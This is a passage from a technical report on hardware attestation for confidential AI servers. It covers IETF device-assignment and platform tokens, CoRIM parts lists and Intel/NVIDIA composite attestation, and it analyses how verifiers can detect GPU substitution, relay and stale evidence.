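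Intel's *TDX Guest Hypervisor Communication Interface 2.0 extension* (2026) defines how a VM and its host communicate about devices. In February it was still a work in progress and did not commit Intel to any product. Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* reported in October that Intel would concentrate its confidential-computing work on TDX, including trusted I/O. This suggests TDX Connect is a long-term priority for Intel, but does not show that customers can use it now.

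Arm's support is at an earlier stage. Kumar K.V posted the fourth version of the guest patches as a request for comments in April 2026, and they follow a beta version of the RMM specification. They cover more of the sequence than Xu's patches. They lock the device, check its evidence against the RMM's digests, and only then enable direct memory access.

Some accelerators will need more than TDISP. CXL, an interconnect that uses the same physical wiring as PCIe, lets the CPU treat an accelerator's memory almost like its own. *Extending Arm CCA Device Assignment to CXL Type-2 Accelerators* (Agrawal, 2026) explains that Arm's existing method protects the part of CXL that works like PCIe but not this shared memory. The conference proposal lists several unsolved problems, including how the VM can attest the shared memory's address range.

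### The IETF's device assignment token

A VM that has admitted a device may need to convince another party that the device is trustworthy. The IETF draft *An EAT Profile for Trustworthy Device Assignment*, by Poirier and colleagues, defines a kind of EAT for this purpose, the Device Assignment Token (DAT). In late August, Smith (2026), in *Call for adoption*, asked the IETF's attestation working group whether to adopt the draft. The group agreed, and by 25 September draft-ietf-rats-eat-da had replaced the earlier individual draft. The group is now responsible for the text, but the profile is not yet a finished standard.

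A DAT contains a profile identifier, a nonce of 8 to 64 bytes and a submodule for each device. For a device that supports SPDM, the submodule can hold the following claims.

| Claim | Contents | Optional? |
|---|---|---|
| Measurements | Up to 239 hashes or raw values, such as firmware hashes and configuration | Required unless certificates are present |
| Certificates | The device's certificate chains, from up to eight slots | Required unless measurements are present |
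| Measurement signature | The device's signature, both sides' nonces and the signed messages | Yes |
| Challenge signature | A similar signature from SPDM's authentication exchange | Yes, and only with certificates |
| Interface report | Memory ranges, interrupt settings and other details from TDISP | Yes |
| Negotiated state | The SPDM version, capabilities and algorithms that the two sides agreed on | Yes |

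The token can also include older devices without SPDM. The submodule for such a device needs only the vendor and model numbers from its PCIe registers. The device does not sign these numbers, and an imitation could copy them. This evidence may be acceptable for a network card that carries only encrypted traffic, but a verifier should not accept it for a GPU.

The token is normally one part of a larger collection of evidence. In the draft's example, a lead attester program in the VM receives the verifier's nonce and sends it to the CPU platform and every device. The program then gathers their evidence, converts the device evidence into a DAT and puts it with the platform's evidence in a signed wrapper. The DAT can have its own signature or rely on the wrapper's. Poirier and colleagues name `ratsd`, from the open-source project Veraison, as a program that works this way.

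The lead attester may check the devices itself before repackaging their claims. The same format can therefore hold either raw evidence or the lead attester's conclusions, and according to the draft, the receiver may not always be able to tell which it has. The wrapper has a field that can mark which one it contains, and a careful verifier should probably require it.

The lead attester also needs access to the evidence, but it is an ordinary program, and the interface report goes to the VM's kernel. In the March 2026 thread *Add tsm_tdi_status*, kernel developers were still discussing whether and how to make the report available outside the kernel.

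### What an outside verifier can confirm

In the two-building example, the server in building A contains an untrustworthy GPU, and the host forwards the SPDM messages to a good GPU in building B. The TSM then gives the link keys to the good GPU. The GPU in building A cannot decrypt the packets that reach it, so the VM's data stays safe even though the hardware doesn't measure the distance to the GPU. The host could try to forward the PCIe packets to building B as well, but the data would then reach only the good GPU.

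The outside verifier is in a weaker position because it cannot tell from the device's evidence whether the VM admitted the GPU properly. Suppose a careless program in the VM never uses TDISP and instead accepts a file of evidence that the host obtained from the good GPU. If the program puts the certificates and signed measurements into a DAT, the device's signature in this token proves exactly as much as it would if the VM had admitted the GPU properly.

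| What the verifier wants to know | What the DAT provides |
|---|---|
| Is the device genuine, with known firmware? | Certificates and signed measurements, if the lead attester includes them |
| Is the device's signature new? | A 32-byte nonce under the device's signature |
| Did the device lock its interface? | The interface report, without a device signature |
| Did the VM accept the interface? | No direct answer, since a locked interface and a running one can both supply a report |
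| Does the interface belong to this VM? | No claim |
| Did the TSM set the link keys? | No claim |

A device supplies an interface report only after it has locked the interface. Poirier and colleagues argue that a third party can trust the device to enforce the lock because the third party can verify the firmware's measurement and signature. That is a good reason to trust a report that really came from the device, but a dishonest lead attester could combine genuine signed measurements with an invented report. The device's signature on its measurements covers only the SPDM negotiation and the measurement messages, and the claim for the report has no signature of its own.

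Even the device's signature is optional. The draft's sample token includes measurements and certificates for two devices, but no signatures or interface reports. A verifier that received such a token would have to trust the lead attester for everything in it. The sample's nonce is 64 bytes long, twice the size of an SPDM nonce, and the draft doesn't specify how to derive one from the other. Each deployment therefore needs its own rule, such as hashing the longer nonce, and the verifier has to use the same rule.

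A verifier can also misread the names in the token. Each SPDM device's name comes from its certificate, which normally belongs to the whole card, while TDISP admits individual functions. Two VMs using different functions of one network card could therefore present the same name and certificate. The verifier might then count the card twice, or assume that a VM has sole use of a card that it shares.

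The outside verifier can still reach a sound conclusion, but only by relying on the measured guest software, as with encrypted staging. It must verify from the CPU's quote that the VM runs a lead attester that accepts devices only through the TSM and describes them accurately, and that this lead attester holds the key that signed the wrapper. TDISP simplifies the guest software, which no longer has to manage session keys or compare certificates from two exchanges.

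A statement signed by the TSM would remove much of this dependence. It could contain the VM's identity, hashes of the device's certificate and interface report, and the interface's current state. Arm's RMM already provides hashes of the certificate, measurements and report to the VM, so it mainly lacks a signature that outsiders can check. The draft defines no claim for such a statement, but it allows a platform's own token to contain a DAT, and that token could also carry such a claim. The signature would still come from the CPU's side, so an attacker with a stolen CPU key might be able to forge both it and the quote.

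## Signing and checking one token for the whole platform

A confidential VM can attest only to the devices it uses. The same server may contain an idle GPU, a network card that belongs to another customer's VM, and motherboard firmware that started before any VM existed. Sun and colleagues propose a single token that covers all these parts. The platform root of trust acts as lead attester and signs the token, so no customer's VM has to take part.

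The proposal is a work in progress. Its first version appeared on 1 September 2026 and expires on 5 March 2027, and the IETF's attestation working group has not adopted it.

The design has to accommodate devices that report in different ways. Some return signed SPDM measurements, some issue their own EAT, and some put another format, DICE Concise Evidence, inside their SPDM measurements. Software can't translate these into a common format without invalidating the devices' signatures, because a signature covers exact bytes. The root of trust is also a small chip with limited firmware. If it had to report on itself the way a GPU does, its maker would have to add a complete SPDM responder just for this. Sun and colleagues avoid both problems by leaving the device evidence in its original form and having the root of trust sign only short hashes of it.

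### How the token is built

The untrusted collector does most of the work.

1. The verifier sends a new 32-byte nonce.
2. The collector passes the nonce to each device and gets signed evidence back.
3. The collector places each device's evidence, unaltered, in a small wrapper. It gives each wrapper a label, such as `env.gpu.3`, and computes its SHA-384 hash, which is 48 bytes long.
4. The root of trust receives the labels and hashes. It adds the nonce, its own identifier and its measurements of itself and the platform firmware, and signs the result.
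5. The collector attaches the wrapped evidence and sends everything to the verifier.

The root of trust needs only a hash of each device's evidence, so its input grows with the number of devices but not with the size of their reports. This suits a small chip. But the root of trust can't check whether a hash comes from a genuine GPU report or from random bytes. Richardson and colleagues call it a "signing fool". The design's security therefore depends on how well the verifier later checks the original evidence.

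The signed token contains the following claims.

| Claim | Contents |
|---|---|
| Nonce | The verifier's 32 bytes |
| Profile | An identifier for the set of rules that the token follows |
| Identifier | A permanent identifier for the root of trust, 7 to 33 bytes long |
| Measurements | The state of the root of trust and the platform firmware |
| Device digests | A label and a SHA-384 hash for each device |
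| Locator (optional) | An address where the verifier may find the list of expected parts |

The locator only helps the verifier find a list. The verifier still has to decide whose list to trust.

Sun and colleagues fix almost every technical choice, including the hash function, the signature algorithm (ES384) and the encoding (CBOR, a compact binary format). This makes the proposal a full profile, which Lundblade and colleagues define as one that lets any complying receiver decode, verify and check the freshness of every token from any complying sender. Because the algorithm is fixed, an attacker can't push the two sides towards a weaker one, but changing it requires a new profile. ES384 uses elliptic curves, which a sufficiently large quantum computer could break. Lundblade and colleagues suggest deriving a second full profile from the first once designers have settled on post-quantum algorithms.

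### Matching the digests to the evidence

The verifier receives a signed token and, beside it, a set of labelled evidence. EAT calls this combination a detached EAT bundle. Let *D* be the list of hashes in the signed token and *C* the evidence outside it, both indexed by label. The bundle is valid only if

labels(*D*) = labels(*C*), and *D*[*e*] = SHA-384(*C*[*e*]) for every label *e*.

If the token contains a hash for `env.nic.2` but the evidence for that card is missing, the verifier must reject the bundle. It must also reject a bundle with evidence for `env.gpu.9` if the token has no hash under that label. Otherwise, the collector could add evidence whose hash the root of trust never signed, and a carelessly written program might treat the signature as covering it.

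The hash has to cover the same bytes on both sides. CBOR allows several encodings of the same data, each with a different hash, so Sun and colleagues require a deterministic encoding. For an SPDM device, the hashed bytes include the signed measurements and the device's certificate chain.

In an ordinary detached bundle, a label only pairs a hash with its evidence. Lundblade and colleagues note that a label can be as short as one byte, and that whoever builds the bundle must keep the labels unique. Sun and colleagues also use the label to name a position in the server. The operator assigns the labels, which must start with `env` and be at most 64 bytes long. A label stays with its position, so if a technician replaces GPU 3, the new GPU's evidence also has the label `env.gpu.3`.

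### Why each device's signature and nonce still need checking

Suppose the collector hides outdated firmware on GPU 3 by writing a false report that contains the approved measurements. It hashes the report and submits the hash to the root of trust, which signs it with the others. The outer signature is valid, the labels match and the hash is correct, so the verifier will detect the false report only if it checks the GPU's own signature, which the collector cannot forge. Sun and colleagues therefore require the verifier to validate both layers.

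A genuine signature doesn't prove that a report is current. The collector could submit a report that GPU 3 signed last month, before somebody changed its firmware, and only the nonce would be wrong. The verifier must reject any device evidence in which the nonce is missing, unverifiable or different from the one it sent.

This rule is a problem for older hardware that cannot sign a nonce. Sun and colleagues tell the collector to use the nonce with every "nonce-capable" device, which suggests that a bundle could also include devices that cannot sign one. But the verifier would have to reject their evidence, so the bundle would fail. The operator would have to replace such a device or leave it out of the bundle, in which case the verifier's list of expected parts could not require it.

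Before an SPDM device reports its measurements, the two sides negotiate a protocol version, capabilities and algorithms. In SPDM 1.0 and 1.1, the signature on the measurements doesn't cover this negotiation. The collector has to supply a separate record of it, and nothing prevents the collector from changing that record. A verifier whose policy depends on the negotiated settings should accept only version 1.2 or later.

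### The draft's example and the size of a real token

Sun and colleagues include a complete 1,682-byte bundle for a platform with one accelerator and one network card. Its encoding divides as follows.

| Part of the bundle | Bytes |
|---|---|
| Signed token | 946 |
| Accelerator's evidence | 677 |
| Network card's evidence | 24 |
| Labels and encoding around the evidence | 35 |

The 946-byte token contains 360 bytes of claims. The root of trust's certificate takes up 393 bytes, its signature 96, and headers and encoding the rest.

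Programmers can use the example to test whether their software decodes and hashes a bundle correctly, but it doesn't show how large real evidence is. The network card's 24 bytes are a placeholder for an SPDM exchange and certificate chain, which would normally take up thousands of bytes. The accelerator's evidence is a properly signed token, but its only claims are the nonce and a device identifier, so a verifier could learn which accelerator had answered but not what firmware it was running.

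The example server has ten devices besides the root of trust and the customer's VM. Their hashes take up 10 × 48 = 480 bytes. Each entry takes 63 bytes with its encoding and a nine-character label such as `env.gpu.3`, so all ten take 630. If everything else stayed as in the draft's example, the signed token would grow from 946 to 1,448 bytes. An eleventh device would add only another 63 bytes, however long its report was.

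The evidence outside the token would be much larger, at 50,000 bytes if each device produced an assumed 5,000. The root of trust would not have to process this evidence, but the verifier would, and a malicious collector could send far more. Sun and colleagues advise verifiers to limit the size of the bundle, the number of devices and the length of each certificate chain, and to check the structure and the hashes before starting the slower work on each device's evidence.

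### The verifier's checks in order

Sun and colleagues list six checks.

1. **Format.** Decode the bundle, and confirm that it has the right type, encoding and algorithms.
2. **Outer signature.** Follow the root of trust's certificates to a root that the verifier already holds, check for revocation, and verify the signature on the token.
3. **Platform claims.** Compare the nonce with the one sent, confirm the profile, and check the root of trust's identifier and measurements.
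4. **Digests.** Require the same labels in the token and the evidence, then recompute every hash.
5. **Device evidence.** Verify each device's signature and certificates, and compare its nonce with the one sent.
6. **Device identities.** Confirm that the identity each device has proved is the one expected for its label.

The root of trust's certificates travel in an unsigned part of the token. If a certificate authority doesn't make applicants prove that they hold the private key, an attacker could get a certificate that ties the root of trust's public key to another identity, and put it in the token. The outer signature would still verify, but the verifier would attribute it to the wrong identity. To prevent this, the signed part of the token includes a hash of the exact certificate that should be used for the root of trust, and the verifier must check that the certificate it received matches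 that hash.

A GPU with outdated firmware could still pass all six checks, since none of them compares the device's measurements with approved values. A server with a missing card could also pass if the collector had left the card out of both the token and the evidence. A complete procedure needs two more checks to catch these cases, and Sun and colleagues leave the detailed rules for them to other specifications.

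7. **Device measurements.** Compare each device's measurements with the values that its maker has approved.
8. **Completeness.** Compare the set of labels in the token with the composition endorsement, a trusted list of which device identities belong in which positions.

### Faults injected into the example server's bundle

Each row of the table shows an otherwise valid bundle from the example server with one fault. The faults are constructed examples, and the right-hand column follows from the rules for each check.

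| Fault | Check that catches it |
|---|---|
| The bundle lacks network card 2's evidence, but the token contains its hash | 4, because the labels differ |
| Both the token and the evidence omit network card 2 | 8 |
| A genuine GPU from another server answers for GPU 3 | 6 |
| GPU 1 answers for both GPU 1 and GPU 2 | 6 |
| GPU 3's report dates from last month | 5, because the nonce is old |
| Somebody alters a byte of GPU 3's signed report after the root of trust signs | 4, because the hash differs |
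| The collector alters that byte before hashing the report | 5, because the GPU's signature fails |
| The two network cards' evidence has each other's labels | 6 |
| GPU 3 runs outdated firmware | 7 |
| The GPU listed for position 3 answers from another building | None |

The two rows about altered bytes show why both layers of checking are needed. The outer hash protects the evidence only after the collector submits it, while the device's signature protects it from the moment the device signs. But the device's signature doesn't cover some parts of the wrapper, such as the record of an older SPDM negotiation.

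Checks 6 and 8 both depend on the composition endorsement. Without it, the verifier could still detect that GPU 1 had answered twice, but it would accept a GPU from another server, the swapped labels or the missing card.

A verifier with a good list could detect the same substitutions without a platform token by asking each of the ten devices for evidence separately, using the same nonce. The combined token adds the measurements of the platform firmware and a single signed record of what the collector submitted. An auditor can use that record later to check that nobody who handled the bundle has removed a device's evidence since the root of trust signed. The outer signature doesn't protect against someone who can request a new one, such as an operator who controls the collector, because they could ask the root of trust to sign another set of hashes with the same nonce.

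### The composition endorsement and CoRIM

A verifier needs the list of expected parts in a format it can process and attribute to a source. *Concise Reference Integrity Manifest* (Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues, 2026) defines a suitable format, CoRIM. A CoRIM file is normally signed and contains expected measurements and other trusted statements about equipment. The twelfth revision of the draft appeared on 1 November 2026, during last call, the working group's final review.

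Different companies can supply different parts of the information, and ideally each statement comes from whoever knows most about the component. For the example server, the division might look like this.

| Information | Likely source | CoRIM statement |
|---|---|---|
| Approved firmware hashes for a GPU model | GPU maker | Reference values |
| The key that a particular GPU uses to sign evidence | GPU maker | Attest key |
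| The devices that belong in this server | Server maker, and later whoever repairs it | Domain membership |

A domain membership statement names a larger unit and lists its members. Birkholz and colleagues intend it for an integrator, such as the company that assembles a server, to describe a lead attester and its sub-attesters. Each member's entry can contain a vendor, a model and an index that distinguishes identical parts, such as several network cards in one chassis. It can also contain an identifier for a particular device, such as a hash of its public key.

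The list in a composition endorsement has to include that individual identifier to prevent substitution, because CoRIM's matching rules compare only the attributes in the list and ignore anything else in the evidence. An entry with just a vendor, a model and an index of 3 would match any genuine GPU of that model whose evidence had the same index. Ignoring unlisted attributes is useful for firmware values, which normally apply to every device of a model. This is why the verifier ignores the device's individual identifier in the worked example by Birkholz and colleagues.

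The verifier's policy also has to require a successful match. If a listed member is missing, the CoRIM procedure leaves the membership statement out of the accepted facts and moves on to the next statement without rejecting the server. A policy that doesn't require the membership statement would therefore let a server with seven of its eight GPUs pass.

A membership statement matches when the evidence includes every listed member, even if it also includes others. To enforce an exact inventory, a verifier must also reject labels that aren't on the list, but it still wouldn't detect an extra GPU that was left out of the token.

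Matching the membership list doesn't show that the devices are healthy, because the procedure can match the list directly against the devices' evidence even when that evidence agrees with none of the maker's approved values. The verifier has to check the firmware separately.

*Intel Profile for Remote Attestation* (Beaney, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) explains why the expected structure must come from outside the evidence. A failure or compromise can remove part of the evidence without leaving a visible gap. Identical components can also produce identical evidence, and components can be added or removed while the machine runs. The profile puts the expected structure in CoRIM manifests so that verifiers do not infer it from the evidence they receive.

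Most of the protection against substitution depends on the composition endorsement, which is the least developed part of the scheme. None of these documents yet defines a complete one for an AI server. Sun and colleagues leave it to a separate specification and refer readers to the general CoRIM draft. Beaney and colleagues do not expect their profile to be used for writing parts lists. The labels in the platform token are also distinct from CoRIM's identifiers, so each deployment needs a rule for matching `env.gpu.3` to the right entry in the parts list.

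### Who maintains the list

The server maker can write the first list during assembly. After delivery, the operator knows about repairs and replacements, often before anyone else does.

Whom the scheme protects against depends on who signs the list. If the operator signs it, the operator can enter a GPU in building B under `env.gpu.3` from the beginning, and every later check will pass. The operator can still use its own list to detect a compromised host or a technician's mistake across thousands of servers. Sun and colleagues have a similar use in mind, since they describe their token as serving the platform's operator. A model developer or an inspector who distrusts the operator needs a list from the server maker or another independent party.

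That independence is difficult to maintain after the first repair. Suppose the operator replaces GPU 5 and reports the new GPU's identity to the server maker, which updates the list. If the server maker relies only on that report, its signature adds little to the operator's word. It could send its own technician or have an inspector witness the replacement, but either would take time and money whenever a part failed. If it refused to update the list, even an honest operator's servers would fail attestation after ordinary repairs.

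CoRIM has features for keeping such a list current. The file can identify who created each set of statements and who maintains the equipment it describes. A corrected set must have a higher version number and can include an instruction to disregard the set it replaces. Signers can also state the period during which they commit to keeping the file's status information up to date.

The old list must become invalid when the new one takes effect. Otherwise, the operator could keep the old GPU 5 running elsewhere and present it whenever the new one would fail. A verifier can prevent this by requiring a separate CoRIM object called a concise tag list, which specifies the sets of statements currently in force. The verifier ignores any set that the tag list omits, and it rejects the whole tag list if any listed set is unavailable, so it never applies a partial update. An integrator can issue one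 tag list covering statements from several suppliers, such as the GPU maker's approved firmware values and the server maker's list of parts.

### What a passing token leaves open

With a trustworthy list, the verifier can detect missing devices and wrong labels, which it can't do from the root of trust's signature alone. It still can't establish physical position or rule out relay. Suppose the operator moves the listed GPU 3 from building A to building B and puts an unprotected GPU in its slot. The collector forwards the nonce to building B, and the listed GPU signs it. Its identity matches the one expected for `env.gpu.3`, so the platform token passes. The label gives the GPU's logical position, not the connector it is plugged into.

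Sun and colleagues call their protection "identity-based anti-substitution". It makes the two-building trick harder because the operator needs the particular GPU that belongs in that position, rather than any genuine GPU of the right model. The operator also can't use one GPU to answer for several servers, provided the verifier checks that no identity appears on two servers' lists. An inspector can therefore use platform tokens to count the listed chips that can still answer, but not to confirm where those chips are.

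Someone who stole the root of trust's signing key could forge the platform measurements, the labels and the hashes, but not the devices' signatures. The verifier would still require fresh evidence from all ten listed devices, but it would no longer have reliable evidence about the platform firmware or about which machine produced the token.

The bundle also reveals details about the server. Its permanent identifiers let anyone who receives two bundles tell whether they came from the same machine, its labels show how the operator has arranged the server, and its measurements can reveal firmware versions with known flaws. Sun and colleagues recommend restricting the bundle to authorised verifiers and giving relying parties only the result they need.

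### Connecting the platform token to the VM's quote

Sun and colleagues exclude both tenant-side attestation (evidence about the customer's own VM) and combining their token with TDISP. A customer who rents the example server could therefore receive two valid signed documents with no link between them.

| | Platform token | VM's quote |
|---|---|---|
| Signer | Platform root of trust | CPU maker's attestation system |
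| Main contents | Platform firmware and hashes of ten devices' evidence | Software in the VM and 64 bytes of its choosing |
| Who normally collects it | The operator's software | Software in the VM |
| What it lacks | The VM and the processor that signed its quote | The root of trust and, unless the VM adds them, the devices |

An operator could send the platform token from a well-configured server with a quote from a VM on another server, and a shared nonce wouldn't expose this. The customer can't solve this by treating the VM as an eleventh device, because the current version accepts device evidence only as SPDM measurements or an EAT, and an Intel TDX quote is neither.

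To connect the documents, the customer needs to know that the processor that produced the quote is in the server the platform token describes, and that the token lists the devices the VM uses. The server might divide its eight GPUs between two customers, so a list of all eight doesn't show which ones hold a particular customer's weights.

Device identities offer a partial solution. Measured software in the VM can authenticate each GPU in its encrypted session and include the GPU's certificates in the VM's evidence. If these certificates and those in the platform token's evidence lead to the same device identity certificate, the verifier can tell that the VM's GPU is the one listed for, say, position 3. A designer would have to confirm that the GPU presents the same identity to the VM's driver and to the operator's management software.

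The server maker could also list the processor in the composition endorsement, alongside the root of trust, the GPUs and the network cards. Intel issues a certificate for a key specific to each processor, and CoRIM allows an entry to identify a component by a hash of its certificate. A verifier would check the certificate behind the VM's quote against that entry. This would connect the two documents through the server maker's record, but it wouldn't prove that the processor and the root of trust were still in the same chassis.

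Putting a hash of the platform token in the quote's REPORTDATA field would be weaker, because the VM normally has to get the token from the host, and the host could supply a token from another server.

The Device Assignment Token does not provide the link either. Sun and colleagues allow their bundle to include one as a device's evidence, but the root of trust would have no information about which VM admitted the device.

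Without a trusted record connecting the processor to the root of trust, the customer has to rely on the operator to supply the platform token from the right server. This matters most for evidence that the VM cannot easily collect itself, such as the state of the motherboard firmware or of a network card that another VM controls.

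## Writing and reading the verifier's result

A relying party usually decides whether to release a key using only the verifier's signed result. That result can omit the evidence of binding, even if the designer bound the components well.

In the constructed REPORTDATA calculation, the CPU's quote contains a hash that covers the GPU's evidence *E*, so a verifier that has *E* can recompute the hash. But an attestation result normally contains conclusions about the GPU, such as "signature verified", rather than *E* itself, and the relying party cannot check the hash without *E*. The verifier must therefore either compare the hashes and record the outcome in the result, or pass on *E*. If it does neither, the relying party cannot tell from the result whether the GPU belongs to the VM.

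### How Intel builds its composite token

Intel Trust Authority is a cloud service that appraises TDX quotes. According to Intel's June 2026 documentation, it handles a request about a VM and its GPUs as follows.

1. Client software gets a quote from the confidential VM. It separately gets reports and certificates for up to eight GPUs from the NVIDIA driver.
2. The client sends all this evidence to Intel in one request.
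3. Intel verifies the quote and forwards the GPU evidence to NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service.
4. NVIDIA compares the GPU evidence with its expected values and returns a signed result.
5. Intel checks the certificate behind NVIDIA's result and copies the claims into a section called `nvgpu`. It puts the CPU's claims in a section called `tdx` and signs the whole token.

Intel calls this composite attestation because several verifiers contribute and the result covers more than one kind of device. None of the documented steps compares the quote with the GPU evidence. Intel describes the GPU as "local or remote". The driver has to run on the same server as the GPU, but the confidential VM apparently doesn't, so a GPU in another building might be permitted.

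If NVIDIA's service is unavailable, Intel issues no token. Intel can avoid much of this dependence by running a local copy of NVIDIA's verifier, but the copy still needs expected values and revocation data from NVIDIA.

### NVIDIA's part of the result

NVIDIA returns one overall signed token and a separate signed token for each device. The overall token contains a hash for each device, so nobody can swap one device's result for another's afterwards.

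NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* defines the fields in these tokens. They cover the report's signature, certificates, measurements, firmware versions and nonce. None covers the CPU or the confidential VM, which NVIDIA's service cannot check because it receives only the GPU evidence.

According to NVIDIA's *Releases*, the results follow the order of the evidence in the request, so the label `GPU-0` refers to the GPU that the client listed first. It doesn't identify a position in the server, as `env.gpu.3` does in the platform token.

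Until December 2024, a GPU could pass attestation even if NVIDIA had put the certificate for its expected values on hold, which is how NVIDIA marks pre-release drivers. Clients must now opt in to accept those drivers. A relying party that wants only released drivers should require an empty `x-nvidia-attestation-warning` field, because NVIDIA puts a warning there when a certificate is on hold.

### The fields in Intel's sample token

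Intel's documentation includes a sample composite token with the full claims for two GPUs. The table lists the fields that might show a link between the GPUs and the VM, or that a relying party might mistake for one.

| Field | Value in the sample | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `x-nvidia-overall-att-result` | true | The GPUs in the request passed NVIDIA's checks |
| `eat_nonce`, for each GPU | The same 32-byte value for both | The nonce used to attest the GPU |
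| `ueid`, for each GPU | Two different numbers | The GPU's identifier |
| `submods` | A SHA-256 hash for each GPU | Which device results belong to NVIDIA's overall token |
| `attester_runtime_data` | The nonce `aaaaa` and a public key | Data that the client supplied with the quote |
| `tdx_report_data` | A 64-byte value | The contents of REPORTDATA |
| `attester_tcb_status` | OutOfDate | The CPU platform lacks Intel's latest security updates |

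No field ties the GPU evidence to the TDX quote, though REPORTDATA comes closest. Intel's *Attestation tokens and claims* (2026) defines REPORTDATA as a hash over the nonce, the runtime data and any other data that the user or VM supplies. A client could include GPU evidence in that data, but the runtime data in the sample contains only a nonce and a public key.

The nonces don't provide a link either. The GPUs share one nonce, and the VM's nonce is different. Even if all three matched, they would show only that the evidence was fresh.

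The token also identifies its profile, a web page that defines the token's claims. Intel describes the page's list of possible claims as complete, but the list has no section on GPUs. Intel's service may make further, undocumented checks, but a relying party can't rely on them because the token has no field for their results.

A programmer could make a more basic mistake and take the overall pass value for a verdict on the whole server, because it is the only field with "overall" in its name. In the sample, this value is true even though the CPU platform is out of date and subject to six security advisories. A program that read only this value would release the key despite those problems.

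Alibaba Cloud describes a token with the same layout, in which a GPU nonce, the number of GPUs to verify and a GPU result appear alongside claims about the TDX virtual machine.

### What Intel's policies can test

Customers can give Intel a policy, a set of rules that the claims must satisfy. Intel's *Attestation Policies V2* (2024) says that rules can test relationships between different kinds of component, but its sample policies for a CPU and GPUs test the two separately, with one set of rules for the CPU and another for the GPUs.

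A policy probably can't check a hash-based binding, because the permitted functions include comparisons, counting and dates, but no hash function. Intel's list of usable TDX claims also omits REPORTDATA and the runtime data. But that list may be incomplete, since it also omits the hash of the TDX module, which Intel's sample policies use.

The sample multi-GPU policies check every GPU in the token but not the number of GPUs, so a server with eight GPUs would still pass if the client submitted evidence for only seven. A customer can fix this by adding a rule that counts the GPUs in the token.

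A valid Intel signature doesn't show that the evidence passed the customer's policy. Intel normally issues a signed token even if the evidence fails, and lists the failed policies in the `policy_ids_unmatched` field. The client can change this behavior by setting the `PolicyMustMatch` option in the request. But the operator may control the client, so the relying party should look for its own policy's identifier and hash in the list of matched policies. If the request specifies no policy, Intel applies only its built-in checks, which mainly confirm that the evidence can be verified. Intel warns customers never to rely on these checks alone.

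### Adding a link to Intel's token

A designer may be able to add the missing link through the runtime data, which can be up to 1 MiB long and which Intel checks against REPORTDATA. Measured software in the VM would authenticate each GPU in its encrypted session, then list the GPUs' identifiers in the runtime data. The relying party would compare this list with the `ueid` values in the `nvgpu` section and check from the VM's measurements that it ran software known to list only authenticated GPUs. If both checks passed, the relying party could conclude that NVIDIA had appraised the GPUs the VM was using.

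In the constructed example, the VM derives the GPU's nonce from the verifier's nonce and its own public key. Intel's token contains both the GPU's nonce and the runtime data, where the VM can put that key. A relying party that knows the verifier's nonce can therefore repeat the calculation and compare the result with the nonce in the token, without the GPU's original report. This check would detect a GPU result from an earlier challenge or another VM, but it would not rule out a live relay, so the relying party would still depend on the guest software to authenticate the GPU.

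None of this is a documented Intel feature. A designer would have to confirm that the VM can obtain the GPU identifiers in the same form and that Intel's service accepts a nonce derived this way.

### A result format with a claim about binding

*EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026) proposes a result that can include whether the components are bound. The profile, from a group at Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA, covers TDX virtual machines with NVIDIA GPUs on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The July 2026 revision is an individual proposal to the IETF, not a standard.

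The profile builds on EAR, a general format for attestation results that Fossati, Voit and colleagues (2026) define in *EAT Attestation Results*. An EAR token has a section for each component, with a status of "affirming", "warning", "contraindicated" or "none". The token's overall status can be no better than the worst of these, so a faulty GPU limits the overall status even if the CPU is healthy. But a healthy GPU in building B would still count as "affirming".

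Kostal and colleagues therefore include a claim called `ear_all_submods_bound`, which states whether all the components are "provably bound to each other". Its value is "true", "false" or "unknown". They also adopt an all-or-nothing rule, under which a relying party should release secrets only if the verifier has established that every component in the result is bound and trusted. The rule assumes that the set of GPUs never changes and that GPUs don't share confidential data directly.

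The binding claim is optional, even though the rule depends on it. Kostal and colleagues refer readers to the general EAR draft for the claim's definition, but the May 2026 version doesn't define it. Fossati and colleagues also require receivers to ignore any claim they don't recognise. A general-purpose EAR program could therefore ignore a binding value of "false", read an overall status of "affirming" and release the key.

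A verifier can prevent this by lowering the overall status whenever it can't establish binding. Neither draft requires this step, but the format allows it because the worst component sets only an upper limit on the overall status.

The claim's values are text strings. Many languages treat any non-empty string as true, so a program that tests the value directly would accept "false". The program has to compare the value with the exact string "true".

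### The key that receives the secret

A result in this profile can also contain a public key for delivering secrets. The verifier extracts the key from the evidence and puts it in the `ear_managed_keysets` field. The relying party encrypts the model key with this public key, so someone who steals the token can't use it to obtain the model key.

In the sample token from Kostal and colleagues, this transfer key belongs to the VM's virtual TPM. It protects the model key on its way to the VM, but it doesn't protect the weights once the VM has sent them to a GPU. A transfer key therefore can't replace the binding claim.

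Another field, `ear_nvidia_purpose`, records why the GPU produced its evidence. A GPU can produce evidence for the operator's management system as well as for a confidential VM, and a relying party should not release a key on the basis of an infrastructure check. In the sample, the field is set to `CC-Bounce-Buffer`, which presumably refers to encrypted staging through a shared buffer.

### What a verifier should check before writing "true"

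Kostal and colleagues don't specify what a verifier must check before writing "true". Their sample token contains this value, but nothing else in it shows how the verifier established the binding. One verifier might write "true" after comparing device identities, and another after checking only that all the evidence arrived in one request.

For a VM with eight GPUs, "true" should mean that the verifier has established all of the following, in addition to its usual checks on the raw evidence:

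- The TDX quote covers the key that signs any other evidence about the VM, such as a virtual TPM's key.
- Signed evidence from the VM covers the transfer key, and the private key never leaves the VM.
- The VM's measurements match reviewed software that sends data only to GPUs it has authenticated.
- Signed evidence from the VM identifies the GPUs that the software accepted.
- The GPU evidence comes from those same GPUs, with each appearing once and answering the current challenge.

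The requirement that the software be reviewed is probably the hardest to meet. If nobody has reviewed the software, the verifier should write "unknown". "False" would suit a failed comparison, for instance when a GPU report comes from a GPU that the VM didn't list. The draft doesn't define the difference between the two values. Intel's sample composite token would warrant "unknown" based on its documented fields alone.

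Even a justified "true" result applies only to the components in the token. If the collector leaves out GPU 8, the verifier can still correctly report that the VM and the other seven GPUs are bound.

The component statuses need similar care. In the sample from Kostal and colleagues, the CPU's section is "affirming" although its security status is OutOfDate. The GPU's section is also "affirming", although the verifier found no expected values for the GPU's fuses or some of its firmware. The sample doesn't describe a real machine, but it shows how much "affirming" depends on the verifier's policy.

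### A procedure for releasing a model key

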